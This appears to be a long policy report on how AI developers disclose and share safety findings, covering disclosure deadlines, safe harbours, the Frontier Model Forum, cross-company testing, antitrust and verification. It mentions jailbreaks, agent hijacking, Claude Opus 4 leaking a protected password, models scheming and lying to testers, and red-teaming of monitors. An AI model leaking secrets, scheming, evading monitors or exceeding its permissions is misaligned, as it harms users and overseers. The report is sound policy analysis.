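Software makers told Project Zero that immediately shortening the disclosure period would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time. They also warned that staff might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the period in stages to give software makers time to improve.

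### How much deadlines speed up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimated that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The estimates used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Customers were not necessarily safer, because attackers had the details until the patch arrived, even if it arrived sooner.

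Software makers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues thought this might be because CERT/CC communicated better with makers and provided valuable analysis. A trusted go-between, like the threat of publication, may therefore speed up fixes.

Project Zero's own figures are also encouraging. Schoen (2022) reports that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Of the 346 flaws from 2019 to 2021 that makers fixed, they fixed 84% within the 90-day deadline. Only 5% took longer than the deadline plus a 14-day grace period.

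These figures don't prove that the deadline caused the improvement. There was no comparison group without a deadline, the samples for most companies were small, and Project Zero's researchers kept changing what they studied. Schoen suspects that companies deal with Project Zero's reports faster than others, partly because they know the team will publish. If so, deadlines work, but an unknown researcher who sets one may wait longer for a fix.

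### Who controls the date

A deadline is useful only if the finder can publish when it expires. Project Zero can do so because it studies software that anyone can obtain and needs no confidential access from the maker. Although it works for Google, which competes with Apple and Microsoft, it applies the same rules to Google. Of the 376 reports Project Zero made under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, 60 went to Google. In 2015, according to Tech Brew, Microsoft quarrelled with Google over a flaw that Google had disclosed under its rigid 90-day rule.

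METR has no comparable leverage over Anthropic. If METR threatened to publish Anthropic's confidential records after 90 days, Anthropic could sue or stop giving METR access.

Independent finders can also give up their leverage by accepting the conditions that many companies attach to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish in its bounty terms but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. A researcher who accepts this lets Anthropic decide when the flaw can be disclosed. VulnCheck, a company that finds and tracks flaws, says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it will not take part in programmes that prohibit publication. It gives makers a 120-day deadline with no extensions. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effect of any confidentiality agreement before they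 report a flaw.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

Companies also need to warn each other about attacks, but their lawyers may advise against it. A bank that explains how hackers got in may give evidence to customers who want to sue, and competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It covers cyber threat indicators, which describe an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures. An indicator might be the address of a server that controls malicious software, and a defensive measure might be a rule that blocks it. Companies can share this information with the federal government and each other, but the Act does not require them to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

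According to APPA, an association of public power utilities, the Act limits companies' liability for sharing information and protects them against antitrust claims. It also exempts the shared information from public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies do not waive their legal privileges by sharing information, according to Inside Privacy.

Only some AI safety findings would qualify. A report that attackers had made an AI agent leak passwords probably would, because it describes a threat to computer security. A finding that a model helps people plan a biological attack, or lies to its testers, probably would not.

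Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and let it expire on 30 September 2025. A bill enacted on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. On 3 February, President Trump signed a retroactive extension that ran until 30 September 2026 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). According to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), a stopgap measure now keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend them to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

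There is little public evidence of how much companies rely on the Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* that the 2025 lapse had changed how organisations should approach sharing, but Computer Weekly reported that the effect on sharing appeared limited. Companies may not need the protections as much as they say. They may also have expected Congress to restore the law soon, so the lapse is a poor guide to what would happen if the law ended permanently.

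Much of the sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership organisations that usually serve one industry, such as banking or electricity. A member that spots an attack sends the details to the centre, whose analysts can remove the member's name, compare the report with others and warn the other members. A bank can therefore warn its competitors without revealing that it was attacked. ISACs suit information that a whole industry needs and no member profits from hiding. In AI, they would suit reports of new ways to get past safeguards much better than information about the pace of a company's research.

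### Safe harbours and flaw reports for AI

An outsider who wants to test a commercial AI model usually needs an account, which the developer can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get a model to break its rules. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

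They asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Without that promise, it might sue them for unauthorised access to a computer or for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal against any suspension. Neither promise would prevent a criminal prosecution, since a company cannot bind the government.

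A malicious user could pretend to be a researcher, so protection would depend on what the person had done. It therefore matters who judges whether they acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but kept "sole discretion" to decide who qualified. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to decide fairly.

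*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It defines flaws broadly, to include safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security holes. It also proposes a disclosure coordination centre for AI, with roughly the role that CERT/CC has for software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could use tags to direct standard flaw reports. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports of any flaw that affects cybersecurity.

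AI needs such a centre because one trick can get past the safeguards on several companies' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models could have the same weakness. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn every affected company therefore has to work out which companies those are and fill in a different form for each. One form had seven fields and another had 53.

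They built a single form to replace this work. It has six required fields and includes early questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The finder can then send the report to any number of developers, security agencies and incident databases, or download it without sending it. The system does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

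### What developers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbour's scope ambiguous. OpenAI has also opened a bounty for safety problems that do not count as security flaws, including text that reliably hijacks a user's agent.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. They can advertise their participation with a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name any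 company that had adopted the safe harbour.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers could go further without waiting for legislation, by publishing permission to test their models and promising not to retaliate against people who find problems.

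Most of these measures make it safer or easier to tell a developer about a flaw. They do much less to ensure that anyone else hears about it, because a safe harbour can protect researchers from a lawsuit and still let the developer decide when they can publish.

### Flaws that AI models find in other people's software

AI developers now find many software flaws themselves. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its Claude models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Security firms had checked 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as real. However, Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of its reports directly to maintainers without that outside check.

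Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress, but the target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Like Project Zero, Anthropic says other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

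Anthropic and Silvanovich disagree about how soon to publish technical details once there is a patch. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing them in full, so that users can install the patch. Silvanovich thinks this wait no longer helps much because attackers can learn the details from the patch. Her argument is especially strong for open-source software, where anyone can read the code that changed. Anthropic's delay may still slow down less capable attackers.

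Google's Big Sleep, an AI project that looks for software flaws, joined Project Zero's 2025 trial of early public notices. In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for disclosing flaws in other companies' software. One reason was the growing ability of AI systems to find such flaws, according to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers both open-source and commercial products.

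Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines. In mid-2026 VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The leniency is understandable, since many maintainers are volunteers and thousands of reports are a heavy burden. But if finders often let deadlines pass, maintainers will learn to ignore them.

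Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also bound the programme's partners to confidentiality agreements, which it loosened in May 2026. A spokeswoman said partners had asked for the agreements, Tech Brew reports. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing of the findings, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

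Anthropic keeps a public ledger with an entry for each software flaw it has reported or plans to report, a practice that would also be useful for its own safety findings. At first the entry contains little more than a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Readers can't recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nothing has changed. The dates come from Anthropic's own records, so a sceptic would need to save a copy of the ledger to be sure when an entry appeared.

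A developer could also file a hash of its test plan as the sealed entry in a register of dangerous capability tests. This would commit the developer to the plan without revealing it to competitors.

### When there is no patch

Some AI flaws are similar enough to software flaws for a disclosure deadline to work. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the developer can train a filter to catch it, and the researcher can then publish the method. The filter may miss a slightly different wording, but software patches are sometimes incomplete too.

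A dangerous ability is much harder to remove than a software flaw. In the hypothetical biology test, the model raised people's scores by 23 points, and no single faulty line of code was responsible. The developer could make the model refuse more questions, which would also affect students and doctors, or it could limit access to approved users. If the developer had released the weights, it could not withdraw the model. Publishing the full test after 90 days would give attackers the prompts and answers, and the public would have no update to install.

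In software, Project Zero made exceptions to its disclosure deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. Anthropic will negotiate a longer timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical specification. A rule for AI could also require disclosure of the scores and any added safeguards at the deadline, but not the prompts. Companies that make synthetic DNA could then tighten their screening even if nobody had fixed the model.

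Another difficulty is that competitors' models may have the same ability. A macOS fix makes Mac users who install it safer, whatever Microsoft does, but an attacker blocked by one AI developer's safeguard can switch to a rival's model. The finder may therefore have to tell several companies and decide whether to wait for the slowest.

When a developer uses a model only internally, the people who find its flaws will be employees or contracted evaluators, who are generally bound to secrecy. Their contracts could include a disclosure deadline. For example, METR might agree to keep a finding confidential for 90 days, after which it could publish unless the company identified a specific harm that publication would cause. Companies would probably resist this, since they could no longer keep a finding secret just by refusing permission to publish.

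Project Zero's public list would be easier to copy. A similar list for AI could name each model in which someone had reported a serious safeguard failure, with the date of the report and the deadline for publishing the details. An attacker would learn very little from this, because everyone already assumes these models have weaknesses. Other developers would know to check their own models for a similar problem, but until the deadline they would need the finder or their competitor to tell them what to look for.

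## Sharing between competing developers

Competing developers build their models in similar ways, so a developer that finds a weakness in its own model has often learned something about its rivals' models too. Warning them would make everyone safer but could reduce the developer's lead. Since 2025, the leading American companies have shared some findings, mostly the kinds that do least to weaken their competitive position.

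### Why neither company shares first

Suppose that developers A and B each have one safety finding that the other lacks. In this hypothetical example, sharing a finding costs the sharer $4 million, because the rival catches up a little, and saves the rival $6 million, because the rival avoids an accident or months of work.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 6 |
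| **A withholds** | A gains 6, B loses 4 | Neither gains anything |

If B shares, A gains 6 by withholding and only 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A loses 4 by sharing and nothing by withholding. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had shared.

A promise to exchange findings is not enough, because either company can send a watered-down version. Suppose a company loses 4 units of value by sharing a full finding and gains 6 by receiving one, while a vague summary loses its sender 1 and gains its recipient 1. If company A sends its full finding and receives only a summary from company B, A loses 3 overall and B gains 5. A reviewer trusted by both companies can solve this by reading the two findings first and passing them on only if both are complete. Neither company can then get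 the other's finding without sharing its own.

Repeated sharing also encourages honesty. A company that cheats gains 6 once, while an honest one gains 2 in every round. If each company would stop sharing for good once the other cheated, honesty gains more as long as they expect more than three rounds, which requires a better than two-in-three chance of another round after each one. A company that expects to win the race soon has less reason to be honest. Cheating is also hard to punish when nobody can see it, since a rival that sends nothing may have found nothing.

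A legal duty to share changes the payoffs by penalizing withholding. The average penalty has to exceed 4, so if the state catches one case in four, the fine must be more than 16. California's SB 53 does not require developers to tell each other anything, and even if it did, its maximum penalty of $1 million would be far too low on these numbers. With a duty, companies would also not have to worry that their rivals won't reciprocate.

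The table assumes that the two companies are equals. If A has three findings for every one of B's, a full exchange leaves A with a net loss of 6 (it loses 12 and gains 6) and B with a net gain of 14. A would refuse that exchange even with perfect verification, though it might still trade findings one for one. The table also leaves out the public, who may learn nothing from an exchange that benefits both companies.

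The cost of 4 would be much too high for a finding such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), because a developer loses almost nothing by telling a rival about it. It would be about right for a finding that explains why the developer's research has sped up, since the developer could lose a great deal by sharing that.

### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The industry's main channel for sharing findings is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies set up in July 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

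All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or harmful text planted in training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them.
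- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

Only member firms could receive the information, and the Forum described the agreement as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. A contributor to the forum thread *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it. It is also unclear whether a member may use what it receives to improve its own products. If it may, members will be more reluctant to share anything valuable.

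The Forum gave its fullest account of the results in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. It said that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about biology that either a student or an attacker might ask.

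The update included no figures and no example of a company warning its rivals about a dangerous new ability. Such warnings may have been too sensitive to mention. But the examples it did include fit the payoff table, since a company loses little by sharing jailbreaks and every member needs to know about them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to exchange ways of detecting distillation. Bloomberg reported this in April 2026, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for companies that buy AI. The three companies share a commercial interest in this because they all lose money if a competitor copies their models. Their cooperation shows that they can exchange findings through the Forum, but it is little evidence of whether they would share a finding that one of them would rather keep secret.

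In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. It also described how a developer might informally brief a government agency about a new capability or early results from its own red-teaming, with both sides agreeing on what would be useful to share. It distinguished this from incident reporting, which requires a company to notify an authority within a set time. In an informal briefing, the developer can leave out whatever it prefers not to discuss.

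The Forum's independence is open to doubt because its members support it and the public evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum itself. It can more easily keep its members' secrets than complain when one of them shares too little. An outside auditor could read the records of what each member sent and publish a count by category without revealing any company's methods.

The contributor who raised the problem of enforcement also thought that a company's lawyers and press officers might be more willing to let researchers share work on extinction-level risks privately with rivals than to let them publish it, because sharing carries less risk of bad press. This would help the other developers but would not inform the public.

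The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not members, but a jailbreak that works on members' models may well work on theirs. Bringing in Moonshot would be awkward, since OpenAI has linked people associated with the company to a distillation campaign.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

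In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results on 27 August.

Each company tested only models that the other was already selling. OpenAI (2025) accessed Claude through a public API, the connection that customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests, but otherwise the testers had little more access than a paying customer.

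OpenAI's tests gave Claude mixed results:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused as many as 70% of the questions, and were often wrong when they did answer |
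| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse, especially when it reasoned first |

OpenAI also published examples of how the models failed. In one test, Opus 4 had to protect a password. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the user's message as an attempt to extract the password, but then repeated the password in full while working out how to refuse. Anthropic could not have learned from a score alone that the model had recognized the attack and still failed.

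Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs. Briefly's summary of the article, which has the same title, also lists biological weapons and terrorist scenarios. Claude was more cautious but sometimes flattered users to the point of confirming their delusions.

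Each company therefore let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products. OpenAI also reported the results of a test it had designed itself, on which Claude beat OpenAI's models. The commercial harm was modest, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month and could say it had already improved on several of the weaknesses.

The comparison is also limited because OpenAI's testers wrote some of the prompts while attacking OpenAI's own models and then reused them on Claude. Such prompts are good at finding weaknesses that Claude shares with those models, but they could miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

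Anthropic reportedly revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the testing exercise, in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Like METR, a competitor needs the owner's permission to test a model, but it has more commercial disputes with the owner that could end that permission. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and suggested that standard testing tools would make future rounds easier, but it did not announce a second round.

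### When sharing breaks antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it can be evidence of such an agreement. In a market with few sellers, it can also weaken competition even without an agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a customer. The Supreme Court ruled against them even though none had promised to match those prices.

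Advanced AI also has few sellers. If OpenAI knew that Anthropic would not launch its next model until March, it could delay its own launch or keep its prices up until then. Learning that one of Anthropic's filters misses questions about a certain pathogen would not help it do either. Test results for a model already on sale are therefore fairly safe to exchange. Results for an unreleased model are riskier because they show what a competitor is about to offer and perhaps roughly when.

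Companies run a greater legal risk if they agree on what to do about a finding than if they only share it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss the technology. Similarly, AI developers could usefully tell each other that a new monitoring technique catches most sabotage, but they would be forming a cartel if they then agreed that none of them would pay for it.

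Competitors can also break antitrust law by agreeing to be more careful. An American engineering society banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that a profession cannot decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. If AI developers agreed to delay their most capable models until they had better safeguards, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, whatever the motive.

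Existing guidance addresses only parts of the problem. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and the 2015 information-sharing act added legal protection for it. Companies that do research together can notify the government to limit the damages they might have to pay. Nobody wrote these rules for AI safety, and they suit information about a stolen password much better than evidence that a model deceives its testers. The Forum says its system ensures antitrust compliance but has not explained how.

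A developer that withholds safety findings from competitors because of antitrust law can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular exchange. The review takes time, and the answer does not bind private plaintiffs. But a developer that has cited antitrust for years without asking probably has another reason for not sharing. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about test results, incidents and safeguards. The exemption could exclude prices, customers and launch dates, and require the companies to give a regulator a copy of whatever they exchange.

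### Matching the finding to the recipient

Structured sharing means giving specified information to specified recipients under agreed rules. METR published a note on this in June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* Besides competitors, a developer can share with four main audiences.

| Recipient | What it could receive | What this protects | What it leaves to trust |
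|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Scores, comparison figures, basic facts about incidents | Whatever the developer leaves out | That the developer ran the tests as described and reported all of them |
| Government | Details of attacks, results for unreleased models | Secrets from competitors and attackers | That officials understand the material, keep it safe and act on it |
| Outside researchers | Reasoning text and test protocols, under a confidentiality agreement | Commercial details | That the developer chose a fair sample and will let them publish |
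| A trusted intermediary | Findings from several competitors | Each company's methods from the others | That the intermediary is independent, competent and secure |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers for biology tests divides information into what developers should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The default is secrecy, and information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. The European Medicines Agency's default for trial reports is disclosure. Secrecy is a reasonable default for instructions that could help someone make a pathogen, but it is less reasonable for a test score. Companies should not be the only ones who decide which information starts out secret.

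METR already acts as an intermediary to some extent. In early 2026 it had access to the internal models of four competing developers. One of its staff spent three weeks that year attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

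METR therefore knows something about the weak points of two competitors' monitoring, and each company could probably learn from the other's mistakes. METR might be able to pass on the general lesson without naming the source. But its confidentiality rules restrict what its researchers can tell even their colleagues, and OpenAI could easily guess whose system an anonymous warning described. An intermediary would have to agree with developers in advance, by contract, which lessons it may pass on.

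Collecting several companies' secrets in one place also creates a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that its publicly accessible systems had later been systematically probed. It believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

### Protected reports, as in aviation

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that released products have done. They contain few near misses, such as an agent that bypassed its permissions but caused no harm. Aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they are more willing to report to it.

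A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a report. NASA's staff analyse it, remove the details that identify the pilot, and warn others if the report points to a wider hazard. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

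An AI equivalent of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would let an engineer report a near miss to a body that cannot fine the company, and that body could then warn other developers. It would protect the engineer much better than SB 53, which protects only certain employees, and only when they report serious dangers. It would need a statute, because a promise of confidentiality like the one NASA gives pilots would not release an AI engineer from a confidentiality agreement.

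Aviation has many thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides the person. There are so few leading AI developers that a report about an unreleased model could identify the company, and perhaps the team, even after the kind of editing NASA does. The staff editing the reports would also have to remove technical details, which could sometimes include what made the report useful. Everyone would also have to trust that the reports were honest. Because reports are voluntary, a rise in their number could mean that models were behaving worse or that engineers had become more willing to report.

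### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Some techniques let an outsider check a result without receiving the secret behind it. The simplest is a hash, which Anthropic uses in its ledger of software flaws. A hash can later prove that nobody has changed a document, but not that the document was true.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot normally read. Suppose developer A has 1,000 secret jailbreaks and developer B has an unreleased model. They could agree on a short program that tries every jailbreak on the model, check its code, and run it inside the enclave. The enclave would release only the number of jailbreaks that worked, say 37, so neither developer would have to show the other its jailbreaks or model.

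In the payoff table, this might reduce the cost of sharing from 4 to 1. It would reduce the benefit too, because B learns that it has a problem but not which prompts to block. The companies could also agree to release a few of the successful prompts.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything about the secret inputs and without needing the sealed chip. A developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and then prove that the model with that hash scored 64 on a test. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is still far from practical for the largest models.

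With an enclave, the companies have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the program. Neither technique shows that the developer submitted the model it actually uses, or that the test was good. Both techniques are also limited to what a computer can calculate. In the invented biology test, the result depended on 60 volunteers and the experts who marked their plans, so somebody would still have to check how the developer ran the study.

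### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Governments have begun to ask for more sharing between developers. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early warning signs, including directly "between AI companies".

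The signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover, according to the full text reproduced in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They set no deadline for an alert and do not define a serious incident. If OpenAI had signed the same text before its agents broke into the Australian health portal, signing would not have obliged it to tell the government sooner.

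The promise about test results is firmer. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and the results of stress tests. A standard format would make the companies' results easier to compare. But the signatories did not specify in the declaration who decides what is sensitive, so developers will presumably decide for themselves, as they do now.

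Six countries and ten companies initially signed the declaration, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Dutch ministry's list has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The extra countries may have signed later, since the declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

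Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. Of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists, and Amazon, Google and Meta are on neither. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked force, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. It may be mainly useful to the signatories' staff, who can cite it when they argue for telling a competitor about an incident.

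On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), developers would be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. The UK AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

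The compact is still an aim and has no text yet. Burnham said it would have developers report to governments and the public, and he did not mention developers warning each other. But Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies. A state body that tests several developers' models could become the trusted intermediary that the companies lack, if they let it share what it learns.

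The G20 includes both the United States and China, which may give the compact an advantage over the Paris Call. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries to take part. Otherwise, developers in either country would benefit from others' warnings without having to give any (the top right corner of the payoff table). Britain is putting international agreement before a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

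### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their perplexity figures

In the following weeks, two competitors exchanged something valuable without a treaty or contract. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's equivalent.

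Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first and longest stage of its training. If the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it a one-in-seven chance, for a perplexity of 7. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which also falls as models improve.

Pachocki proposed using perplexity to set limits on AI progress. Developers would adopt common limits, and none would cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. The figures show rivals how fast OpenAI's basic training has improved, but not how OpenAI improved it.

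OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of sharing this data with no guarantee that it would get anything in return. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who once refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, thanking the company and saying that it had shared more than Anthropic had. Four days after that article appeared, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind".

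The public does not know whether the loss figures were among the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment a month earlier. But the episode suggests that what a company thinks it must keep secret depends partly on what its rivals have published. Once OpenAI had released its curve, Anthropic gave up less by releasing its own, and withholding it would have looked secretive.

The exchange also differed from the one in the payoff table because it was public, so every other developer can study both curves and publish nothing in return.

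The figures are of limited use as a safety measure. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity does not measure this later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading commercial models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

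Common limits also raise the antitrust problem. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt the limits individually. A company that sets its own limit faces much less legal risk than one that agrees on a limit with its rivals, though a court might ask how companies acting separately arrived at the same number.

Outsiders cannot yet check either company's curve. An evaluator could check one with fairly little effort by choosing text written after the model finished training, which the model cannot have memorised, and watching the company measure the model's perplexity on it. If the evaluator used the same text and units for both companies, it could also compare the two properly. The evaluator would still have to trust each company to bring its best model.
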